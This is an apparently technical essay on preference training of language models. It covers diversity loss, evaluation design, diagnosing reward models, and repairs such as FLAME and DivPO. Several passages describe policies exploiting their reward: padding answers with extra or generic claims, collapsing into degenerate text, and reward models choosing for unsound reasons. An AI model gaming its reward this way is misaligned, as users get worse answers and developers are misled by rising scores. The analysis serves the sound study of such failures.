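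Strong enough training can also make a model less able to depart from its default when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon favoured that side by default, and with more training they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. The experiment did not test story writing, but the same distinction applies there, because a model that writes narrowly by default may still be able to write differently when asked.

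### Evidence that complicates the explanation

Models can also be too diverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares a model's repetition with that of people. It measures repetition as the chance that two responses to the same prompt match, or as their average similarity when exact matches are too rare to be useful. It then divides the model's figure by the human one. The model repeats itself more than people do if the ratio is above 1, and varies more if it is below 1.

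On programming problems, four small models started with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64. On opinion surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues did not test stories or preference training, but their ratio provides a target. A fall in Vendi Score from 6.9 to 2.6 would be easier to interpret next to the score for a set of 16 human stories written for the same prompt.

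Raters' taste also can't explain losses that occur before preference training. Averaged over all 15 tasks in the Olmo study, Think had lost 62% of the base model's diversity by the end of SFT and lost only another 4 points during DPO. Instruct lost 38 points during SFT and 23 during DPO. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work on other models in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

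If preference training made a model favor familiar text in general, the model should also favor it when judging other writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each checkpoint wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts and then judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

The trained models wrote clearly more predictable stories. Surprisal per token, measured with a base model from the other family, was 7% to 9% lower for OLMo-2 and about 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr, and nearly all of the change came at SFT. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, the estimated shift towards the more predictable one was under one percentage point for every trained judge. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten prompts, but a shift of more than about 5 points is unlikely,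 even for the pairs that differed most.

This is evidence against a general preference for predictable text in these two model families. It doesn't rule out bias in the human raters, because that bias could change what a model writes without changing what it picks in a comparison.

### Experts, crowdworkers and model judges

None of these studies had experts and crowdworkers judge the same stories, so they can't show how much the two groups' tastes differ. But they suggest which questions suit each group.

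Crowdworkers seem able to judge whether two stories are alike. For each task, Zhang and colleagues asked 30 of them to rate pairs of outputs on a four-point scale from very similar to very dissimilar. Agreement between raters was high for stories (0.87) and jokes (0.86) and moderate for poems (0.54).

Originality is hard to judge for readers who know little of a genre, because they can't tell a fresh idea from a stock one. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, used a dataset in which three experts each answered yes-or-no questions about 48 stories and explained their answers. Separate questions covered originality of thought, form and theme, and flexibility of structure and perspective. Since experts do not always agree on such questions, the researchers tried to predict each expert's answers instead of an average.

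GPT-5's answers had a correlation of only 0.24 with the expert's, even when it was given an example of the same expert's earlier judgement. It answered yes in only 26% of the cases where the expert did. Smaller models tuned on the experts' answers reached correlations of 0.52 to 0.61, but the formula for one of their inputs includes the expert's written explanation, which could reveal much of the answer.

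Training experts together makes their labels more consistent but also narrows what the labels measure. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators had eight hours of training, discussed their disagreements on 50 practice examples and applied a common rubric. The selection rule then removed pairs without a majority preference. The remaining labels reflect the taste that the experts shared. A single expert might agree with them much less than 100% of the time, and without knowing how often, it is hard to tell how close 81.8% is to the best possible score.

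Model judges need a basic check before anyone relies on them. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their judges to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was "better", but every trained judge failed when asked which was "more creative", and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Larger models may well do better, but the check takes little effort. Training also made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the two stories appeared.

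A judge from the same model family as the writer is also a poor choice. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced their measured preference for their own family by 61%, although the study can't establish that familiarity caused the preference.

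### A protocol with three separate scores

A team can measure all three qualities on one set of responses:

1. **Sampling.** Choose about 100 prompts like those that users write. Sample eight responses to each from the reference model and eight from the tuned model, at the temperature that users will get. Add human responses if they are available.
2. **Quality.** Show readers from the intended audience one random response from each model and ask which is better. Also ask whether each response is acceptable on its own.
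3. **Originality.** Ask at least three people who know the genre to judge single responses, next to a few typical responses to the same prompt so that they can recognise a stock idea. Keep each person's answers separate.
4. **Diversity.** Show crowdworkers two responses from the *same* model and ask how similar they are. Use embedding distances for the remaining pairs if they agree with the human ratings.
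5. **Useful diversity.** Calculate diversity again using only the acceptable responses, so that incoherent stories don't count as variety.

Eight responses to a prompt make 28 pairs, but people don't need to rate them all. Rating two pairs per prompt for each model gives 400 similarity ratings in total. Ratings for the same prompt are not independent, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole prompts, as Nik Khah and Bahreini did.

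Suppose the tuned model wins 70% of the quality comparisons and 50% of the originality comparisons, while its average diversity rating falls from 3.0 to 2.1 out of 4. If raters had instead given one overall verdict on "creative writing", they might have preferred the tuned model 60% of the time, and the team would have reported an improvement. The separate scores show that its stories are better written but no more original, and that they vary less than before.

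The team should then ask the tuned model for several different stories in one request and measure diversity again. If most of the variety comes back, changing the prompt may be enough for a brainstorming tool; otherwise, the team will need to look at the training.

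## Finding the stage at which a quality was lost

A team whose tuned model scores badly on some quality has five explanations to choose between:

- The paired responses did not differ in that quality.
- The responses differed, but raters did not reward the better ones.
- Raters rewarded the quality, but the reward model did not learn to.
- The reward model learned it, but optimisation traded it away for something that earned more reward.
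- The model is fine, and the evaluation misread it.

The remedy depends on the stage at which the quality was lost. New preference pairs can fix a dataset in which the responses never differed in that quality, but they can't fix a faulty evaluation.

### Five tests in order

Evaluation is the last stage of the pipeline, but a team should check it first. Otherwise the team may spend weeks looking for the cause of a drop in quality that never happened. The other tests follow the order of training.

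| Possible cause | What to compute | Sample | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation misread the quality | The gap between the tuned and reference models, using a more reliable check | A few hundred responses from each model to the same prompts | The gap disappears |
| Pairs did not vary | The share of pairs that differ in the quality | About 500 random preference pairs | Only a few percent differ |
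| Raters did not reward it | How often raters chose the better response | At least 150 pairs that differ | Close to 50%, or lower |
| Reward model did not learn it | How often the reward model scores the better response higher | Differing pairs kept out of its training, plus edited pairs | Well below the raters' rate |
| Optimisation traded it away | The quality of the highest-reward response, minus the average for the same prompt | Eight or more responses per prompt from the reference model | Negative, or positive although the tuned model got worse |

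For factuality, it is more reliable to have people compare claims with sources, since crowdworkers miss many errors in assertive text. The team should also score every checkpoint it has kept. In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, the Instruct model lost 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, during reinforcement learning, after DPO had slightly increased it. If a quality had already fallen by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the preference data did not cause that drop.

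Chance and software faults can also make a quality appear lost. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, lists a two-point gain from a single training run among the signs of a faulty evaluation. A two-point loss from one run deserves the same suspicion. The book also describes runs in which the reward never changes and no error message appears, which suggests a fault in the software connecting the parts of the training system.

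The data audit supplies the numbers for the pairs and the raters. If the raters chose the more accurate response about 50% of the time, repeating some comparisons with checked facts provided helps show whether they missed the errors or didn't mind them.

The team needs to test the reward model on pairs it never trained on, because it may have memorised its training pairs. Pairs edited so that only one fact differs show whether the model responds to accuracy itself or to a feature that usually accompanies it. DPO has no separate reward model, so the team can instead compute the policy's implied reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, for both responses in each pair.

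Best-of-N sampling with the existing reward model tests whether the quality was lost during optimisation. If the highest-reward responses are worse than average on that quality before any training, the reward favours responses that lack it, and even a perfect training algorithm would reduce it. If they are better than average but the tuned model is worse than the original, the problem arose during training. Repeating the comparison at later checkpoints would then show when the highest-reward responses became worse than average.

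*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) is a good example of that last step. It records whether each of the 25,600 answers a model wrote during training was correct, and compares this with the reward. The gap between the two stayed flat, so the model had not learned to exploit the reward. The records also showed why a better reward had improved the model only partly. In 57% of the groups of eight answers to one question, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so the model could learn almost nothing from the reward in those groups.

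More than one test can fail. If the preference pairs never differed in factuality, that explains why training did not improve factuality, but not why factuality fell. A team investigating a fall should therefore run the optimisation test even after finding a gap in the data.

### What the usual training metrics miss

During training, most teams watch the average reward and the accuracy on held-out preference pairs. Neither number measures any single quality, and both can look good while the model gets worse overall.

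Ivison and colleagues tested whether a better reward model produces a better policy. They trained reward models of two sizes, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets that included it, then used each to tune the same 13-billion-parameter model with PPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
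| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

Adding data raised the smaller reward model's benchmark score by almost 19 points, but the average score of the policy tuned with it fell by 0.6. A very large gain on the benchmark can therefore bring no visible improvement in the policy. With only four reward models and such small differences between the policies, the results don't show that a better reward model does harm. The averages also hide differences between skills. The larger UltraFeedback reward model raised the policy's GSM8K score from 53.0 to 58.0 and changed most other scores little.

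In the same study, one difference clearly arose after the labeling stage. The DPO and PPO models were trained on the same 60,908 pairs from Nectar, a dataset with machine-generated rankings, but the DPO model scored 68.1 on TruthfulQA and the PPO model 60.1. Because both models used the same pairs and labels, auditing that data could not explain the eight-point gap. With UltraFeedback, PPO scored about two points higher than DPO, so PPO does not always do worse.

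Held-out accuracy can rise as a model stops producing usable text. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on ranked lists of four driving decisions. On 600 new lists, the model put the best decision first 99.5% of the time, but 96% of the text it generated was degenerate, mostly repetitions of the meaningless string "textt".

This can happen because a ranking loss depends only on the difference between the scores of better and worse responses. In four runs that collapsed, training had added a shared shift to the model's internal states. The shift alone made each token of both the chosen and the rejected responses at least three million times less probable, but it changed the ratio between them by at most a factor of 15. The loss therefore did little to prevent the shift.

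Li and colleagues then compared 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback. For 300 held-out prompts, they used two public reward models to score a response from each tuned model against one from the base model. Runs that ranked held-out pairs more accurately beat the base model less often, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79.

Those figures may not hold for all preference training. The runs used different losses and settings, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between training methods. The judges were models, and most settings had only one run. Standard DPO did not collapse and won about two-thirds of its comparisons with the base model. The worst collapses came from a loss that averages log-probability over tokens and keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses long after the chosen one is ahead. A team can guard against this failure by plotting the probability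 of the chosen responses as well as the margin, and by reading some of the output.

A rising reward is equally weak evidence. *Aligning to Illusions* swapped between 0% and 50% of the preference labels in HH-RLHF and trained a reward model on each version. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 points. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. As the number of candidates grew, the model trained with half the labels swapped gave its selections steadily higher scores, but the reward model trained on the original labels rated them no better than random responses.

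Selecting the highest-scoring response raises the average score under any scoring rule. Even if the scores were random draws from a bell curve, the highest of 64 would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. A rising score therefore shows that the selection worked, but not whether the reward was right. The corrupted reward model's scores were not random, though, because it favoured longer responses more than the original did.

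Accuracy fell to chance when half the labels were wrong, so measuring it would have exposed that extreme case. In practice, smaller amounts of corruption are the concern. The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning, and its judge was trained on HH-RLHF labels, which are themselves noisy.

Training reward is also a poor measure for comparing runs on different data. *CircuitLens* (2026) found a correlation of −0.18 between reward and later accuracy across runs that trained on different selections of problems with checkable answers. One selection ended with the lowest reward, 0.265, and the highest GSM8K score. A model earns less reward when it trains on hard problems, regardless of how much it learns from them.

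### Whether reward-model benchmarks predict the tuned model

A public benchmark would be a convenient substitute for the reward-model test, particularly if it covered the quality in question. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a factuality subset of 475 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model must score one accurate response above three inaccurate ones, so guessing earns 25%. Some of the inaccurate responses contain ordinary mistakes, and others come from models instructed to make subtle errors. Two language models had to agree on the labels. Reward models detected the planted errors more easily, so a good score may overstate how well they detect natural ones.

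Across 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling, where the reward model picks the best of 16 responses. Factuality was the most predictive subset. But the tasks used to measure performance were mostly mathematics, code, reasoning and following instructions. The closest to a factuality test was PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its correlation with the benchmark was among the lower ones. A high score on the factuality subset is therefore a good sign that a reward model is generally useful, but there is little evidence that it predicts factuality in particular.

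After PPO, the agreement mostly disappears. Malik and colleagues tuned the same model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 of the reward models:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9 that matched the policy's model family and training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 weak ones, included for contrast | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 5 from another model family or trained on other prompts | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

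The policy started at 54.1, and the reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved it by only 0.4 points. These results give a correlation of 0.72 across all 17 reward models and −0.72 without the three weak ones. The benchmark can therefore identify a very poor reward model, but it can't rank the good ones. Malik and colleagues recommend training one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished reward model.

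Most other comparisons also find a weak link between reward model accuracy and policy performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation, while *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used three tasks, including factuality, and found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than highly accurate ones. However, all its reward models were built on Longformer, an older and much smaller kind of network.

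Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The reward models' ranking accuracy correlated only weakly (below 0.4), and sometimes negatively, with the improvement after training. The ground truth was another reward model, so the result depends on that model's scores. Their theory suggests that accuracy predicts so little because it counts every wrong ranking equally, even though overrating a response that the policy almost never writes barely affects training. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, because the policy might otherwise settle on it and stop finding better ones.

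A reward model can also choose correctly for the wrong reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that explain their choices. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2. Reward rose steadily in training with either model, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On the benchmark, 20% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices and 37% of RRM-32B's came with unsound reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because of its bullet points.

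Counting a reward model's choice only when it was correct and the reasons were sound raised the correlation with training results from 0.38 to 0.92. That figure comes from a small group of closely related reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give sound reasons. A single model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged the others against them. Still, the idea applies to factuality. A reward model that prefers accurate answers because they contain more dates will probably teach a policy to add dates.

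Reward model benchmarks seem to predict a policy's results better when they target the quality that the team will evaluate. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for users' individual preferences. Each benchmark's makers ran the comparison themselves, so independent tests would be useful. For now, these results are a reason for a team to build a few hundred factuality pairs from its own prompts instead of relying on a leaderboard.

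### An invented case

Suppose a team tunes a model to answer history questions. Measured with an automatic scorer, the share of correct claims falls from 78% in the SFT model to 70% after PPO. All figures here are invented.

**Evaluation.** People check five random claims from each of 400 responses per model against sources, without knowing which model wrote each response. They find 80% of claims correct before PPO and 74% after. The scorer overestimated the fall, but the fall is real, because 6 points is more than the margin of error of about 3 points.

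The team checks 600 preference pairs held out from reward-model training. In 150 of them (25%), one response is clearly more accurate than the other, so the reward model could have learned something about accuracy from the preference data.

The raters chose the more accurate response in 102 of those 150 pairs, or 68%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so they favored accuracy either directly or through something correlated with it.

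The reward model scores the more accurate response higher in 99 of the 150 pairs, or 66%, which is close to the raters' rate. In 200 edited pairs that differ by a single fact, it scores the correct version higher 70% of the time. If that figure had been 52%, the team would have concluded that the reward model had learned little about accuracy itself.

To check the optimisation stage, the team samples eight responses to each of 200 prompts from the SFT model and scores them with the reward model. The team counts correct claims with the automatic scorer, after using the human checks to correct for the scorer's errors.

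| Responses | Claims per response | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, all responses | 15 | 80% |
| SFT model, highest-reward response of eight | 20 | 76% |
| Tuned model | 25 | 74% |

The highest-reward responses are longer and less accurate than average before any training. In a regression within prompts, each additional claim adds 0.15 to the reward, and a false claim also loses 0.30. An extra claim therefore raises the expected reward unless it is more likely to be false than true. The SFT model's responses contain 12 correct claims on average and the tuned model's contain 18.5, so about 65% of the ten extra claims are correct. Adding one raises the expected reward by 0.15 − 0.35 × 0.30, or about 0.05. PPO raised the reward by training the model to say more, even though the reward model penalised errors.

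The team can confirm this without another training run by picking the highest-reward response only from those with 13 to 17 claims, which raises the share of correct claims to 82%. The reward does favour accuracy among responses of similar length, but optimisation increased detail and reduced accuracy.

Held-out accuracy could not have revealed the problem because stronger models had written the responses in the preference pairs. Their extra details were usually correct, so raters seldom had to choose between a detailed answer and an accurate one. When the team's own model went beyond the facts it could reliably recall, adding detail made its answers less accurate.

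## Adding a missing quality to the training signal

The team with the invented history model found that PPO had rewarded extra detail, which the model often got wrong. The team can fix this at several points in the pipeline. The options differ in what they require and how much evidence supports them.

| Repair | What it needs | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each aspect separately | Raters who can judge each aspect | A gain that could be noise | More judgements per pair |
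| Relabel pairs that reward the wrong thing | A way to find those pairs | A much better safety score for a reward model | The developer overrules its raters |
| Reward factuality | A claim checker and the model's own responses | Fewer false claims without a loss in helpfulness | Computing power, and irrelevant answers if the reward is incomplete |
| Choose rare responses as the preferred ones | Many responses per prompt and a measure of diversity | Much more varied word lists, somewhat more varied stories | Lower quality as the selection loosens |
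| Train a reward model for stories | Thousands of labelled story comparisons | Readers preferred the resulting stories | The reward reflects one group's taste |
| Subtract a penalty from the reward | A detector for the unwanted behaviour | A derivation, but no test | The policy can exploit whatever the detector misses |

### Rating each aspect separately

UltraFeedback gives every response an overall score and separate ratings for aspects such as truthfulness. In their comparison of 14 preference datasets, Ivison and colleagues chose the better response in each pair by overall score for one DPO run and by average aspect rating for another. The model trained with the aspect ratings averaged 61.0 across their evaluations, compared with 60.3 for the model trained with the overall scores.

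This gap proves very little. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the advantage varied by skill. Aspect ratings did better on reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following by about two points each, and slightly worse on MMLU, coding and safety. The study also lists the same PPO set-up twice, with averages of 62.2 and 61.7, so two results for one recipe can differ by about half a point. In another test, the researchers trained on 10,000 pairs written by strong, middling or weak models. The middling models' responses gave the best result, 58.1, and the strong models' the worst, 57.3. Few people would draw conclusions from that 0.8-point difference, which is larger than the gap between aspect ratings and overall scores.

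HelpSteer provides a second piece of evidence. Its 9,270 pairs also use averaged aspect ratings, and training on them gave an average of 58.0. This almost matches the 58.1 from HH-RLHF, which has 17 times as many pairs but only overall judgements. However, the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and raters.

A better reason to collect aspect ratings is that a developer can change the weights later. Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for truthfulness, while B scores 2 and 4. With equal weights, A wins, 3.5 to 3.0. If truthfulness counts double, B wins, 3.3 to 3.0, and nobody has to label the pair again. Ivison and colleagues made this kind of choice when they left HelpSteer's verbosity rating out of the average. Averaging still turns the ratings back into one label before training, so each pair gives the model no more information than before.

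### Relabelling what the raters got wrong

The Chatbot Arena votes contained a clear signal that most developers wouldn't want. Ivison and colleagues' starting model scored 91.8 on safety, an average of two tests. One measures how often a model produces toxic text about particular groups, and the other whether it refuses unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that sound similar. Training the starting model with DPO on the 2023 Arena votes produced a model that scored 67.3, and training it on the 2024 votes produced one that scored 58.1. Both models improved at following instructions by more than six points, so a team that evaluated only that skill would have missed the drop in safety.

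The amount of damage also depended on the algorithm. PPO, using a reward model trained on the same 2023 votes, left safety at 79.4, 12 points higher than DPO did.

Ivison and colleagues concluded that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic responses. The audit by Movva and colleagues gives a more specific explanation. They looked for features that separate the responses in a pair and found that voters strongly disliked refusals. When they read the pairs with the highest values for this feature, they found that one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. But voters also disliked responses that avoided sexual content, and this effect didn't change when the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal.

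The audit gives each pair a value for the feature, so it also shows which labels to change. Movva and colleagues reversed the label on up to 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained a small reward model (3 billion parameters) on the result. They tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing earns 25%. Without reversals, the model scored 8.9%, far enough below chance to show that it had learned the voters' preference quite well. After 1,000 reversals it scored 46.2%, and its scores for other skills stayed within the original model's confidence interval.

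This is a large effect for so little work, but at 46.2% the reward model still failed on more than half of the prompts. Nobody tuned a policy with it, and reward-model benchmarks predict tuning results poorly. The obvious side effect to look for is a policy that refuses too much. The pairs with the strongest feature values were mostly correct refusals, but a team that went further down the list would eventually reverse votes against refusals that were unhelpful.

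Relabelling also replaces the raters' judgement with the developer's. This is easier to defend for requests to help with a crime than for a joke the developer finds tasteless, so a team should say which labels it changed and why. Relabelling can affect evaluation too, because Arena votes are also used to rank models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

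For factuality, the pairs whose votes should be reversed are hard to find. A wrong date barely changes a text embedding, so a team would have to check the claims first.

### Factuality pairs from the model's own responses

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows that training a model to prefer the most accurate responses available can be a very poor way to make its answers more factual.

Their pilot study tested Llama 2 7B on biographies. Giving the model access to retrieved documents raised its FActScore, the share of correct facts, from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then made two kinds of preference pair. In one, the chosen response came from the model with documents and the rejected one from the model without them. In the other, both responses came from the model without documents, and the one with the higher FActScore was the chosen response.

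| Model | FActScore | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| After DPO towards responses written with documents | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |
| After DPO towards its own more accurate responses | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |

The first set of pairs had more accurate chosen responses but produced a much worse model. Lin and colleagues think this happened because the documents contained facts the model hadn't learned. Without the documents, it could learn to write similar sentences but had to make up the facts in them. The history team had a similar problem because stronger models had written its preference pairs. The pilot suggests that the team should sample new pairs from its own model.

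The full method, FLAME, extends this to general instructions, using Llama 2 70B. The model first separates instructions that need a factual answer, such as a request for a history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. For ordinary preference pairs, the SFT model rates its own responses on how well they follow the instruction. For factual instructions, a checker also splits each response into facts and looks for evidence for them. The responses with the highest and lowest shares of correct facts become the chosen and rejected responses in an additional pair. Lin and colleagues drop this pair if the two responses' instruction-following scores differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

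That last rule produces pairs that differ in factuality but hardly at all in helpfulness. Without such pairs in the dataset, the weight on factuality is not identifiable.

| Training | Win rate against DPO on instructions only | Biographies | AlpacaFact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 27.1% | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| DPO, instruction pairs only | 50.0% | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| DPO, factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 |
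| DPO, both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| Factual SFT, then both kinds of pair | 51.2% | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

The last three columns are FActScores on three sets of prompts, and the win rates are based on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. Training on instruction pairs alone lowered factuality on biographies and FAVA but raised it on AlpacaFact. Training on factuality pairs alone still improved the win rate over SFT, though by much less. Using either kind of pair alone can therefore have a drawback, but the two goals conflict only partly.

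Training the ordinary SFT model on both kinds of pair improved every measure, but the gain over SFT on biographies was only 0.2 points, and factuality was lower than with factuality pairs alone. For the model in the last row, Lin and colleagues also changed the supervised stage, replacing the human-written examples for factual instructions with responses sampled from the pretrained model, again to avoid teaching it unfamiliar facts. This model matched or beat the factuality-only model on all three sets and kept its win rate.

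Part of the improvement comes from saying less. Asked about the actress Marianne McAndrew, the model trained on instructions alone wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a fairly short one. Both gave plenty of detail about a well-known actor. Most users would probably want the level of detail to vary this way. FLAME also didn't simply avoid giving details, since its biographies averaged 25.9 correct facts and 28.5 wrong ones, compared with 24.6 and 35.0 for the model trained on instructions alone.

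Deciding which instructions are factual helped. Creating factuality pairs for every instruction, rather than only the factual ones, made biographies slightly more accurate but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. Sorting individual sentences in the same way made results worse, probably because the model sorted them badly.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Factuality pairs inherently favour short answers. If a model writes ten responses to a question, the most accurate one often leaves out the doubtful claims. The chosen responses are then shorter on average, and a model trained on them with DPO can learn to shorten its answers more easily than to make them accurate.

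Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by pairing only responses whose lengths differed by at most about 10% and whose precision differed by more than 10 points. SFT and DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's precision from 45.0% to 67.8%, and the number of supported claims per response rose slightly, from 23.5 to 25.7. The rule worked in that the answers weren't empty, but a GPT-4o judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 37.8% of the time.

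Their alternative was online reinforcement learning, with a reward computed for each new response. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$ in total, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is precision. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero and lowers the scores of very short answers, since one correct claim out of one scores 0.5, while 20 out of 20 score 0.95. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

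With $\mu = 0.1$, winning that comparison is worth about as much as ten points of precision. The researchers tried several weights:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
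| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model in the third row has the highest precision and makes far more correct claims than the original model, but its answers won the fewest comparisons. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had padded them with true but general statements. A team that evaluated only precision and detail would have picked this model as the best of the six.

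Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers in this experiment. The model wrote more supported claims than before but lost on relevance instead, so it isn't easy to predict which shortcut a model will take. The main model that Chen and colleagues report, in the fourth row, has $\lambda = 0$. It therefore gets no explicit reward for detail, though the published reward has a term for it.

Such a reward takes a lot of computation. The original VeriScore needed about two minutes to check a response, which is far too slow for training, where every step produces new responses. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the checking steps in parallel, and used 32 high-end Nvidia chips for checking in addition to 40 for training and generating responses. They also had a language model write their training prompts, because sorting real users' questions into factual and non-factual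 ones had proved unreliable. Nobody checked the final answers by hand. The paper cites an estimate of about $4 per response for that, or roughly $800 for a sample of 200. I think a manual check would have been worth the money, considering how often VeriScore rejects true claims.

### Pairs that favour rare responses

A preference label on two responses can't record diversity. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, get around this by looking at a whole set of responses before they choose the pair. Their method, DivPO, has these steps:

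1. Sample many responses to a prompt from the model (100 in their story experiment).
2. Score each one with a reward model.
3. Put responses near the top of the reward range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A threshold $\rho$ sets how near.
4. Choose the *most* unusual response in the top group and reject the *least* unusual one in the bottom group.
5. Train on these pairs with the normal DPO loss.

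If the rewards for a prompt run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, the top group contains the responses with rewards of 7 or more, and the bottom group contains those with rewards of 3 or less. With $\rho = 0$, the method is ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses. The simplest measure of how unusual a response is uses its probability under the model. Favoring low-probability responses directly opposes any tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried measuring how common the response's words are and asking a language model to judge how unusual the response is.

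One test asked for random people, each with a first name, a city and a job. Llama 3.1 8B called more than one in ten of them Astrid. In the original model's valid answers, an average of 24% of the names, cities and jobs were unique. Online DPO, which samples new responses throughout training, reduced this to 9%, and online DivPO raised it to 54%.

For stories, the headline result is a 74.6% increase in diversity over DPO, with a 6.4% drop in the reward model's score. That figure comes from a task in which the model only lists five words that might appear in a story with a given title. For "The Eyes of the World", DPO suggested "witness" in 11 of 16 lists, and DivPO used nearly twice as many different words. To get full stories, the researchers gave each list to the original, untuned model and had it write a paragraph:

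| Source of the word lists | Different words in 16 stories | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At a threshold of 30%, DivPO's stories contain 15% more distinct words than DPO's and 6% more than the original model's. This is a useful gain, but far below 74.6%. Vocabulary can also grow while content becomes more similar, as happened in the Olmo 3 stories, so showing that DivPO's stories differ in content would require human judges, or at least a measure of meaning. The quality score comes from a general reward model, which may be barely sensitive to creativity.

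### Reward models for stories

DivPO needs no new human labels. Originality and quality probably do, because someone has to say which story is better.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a reward model that writes an analysis of two stories before it picks one. They began with more than 4,000 pairs that, according to the paper's main text, professional screenwriters had labelled. The labels contained only the verdict, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain each choice twice, swapping the order of the stories. They kept about 1,400 explanations whose verdict matched the label both times and used them for supervised fine-tuning.

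Li and colleagues used the remaining labelled pairs, plus pairs on which several strong language models had agreed, to train the reward model in a round of reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of +1 when it matched the label and −1 when it did not.

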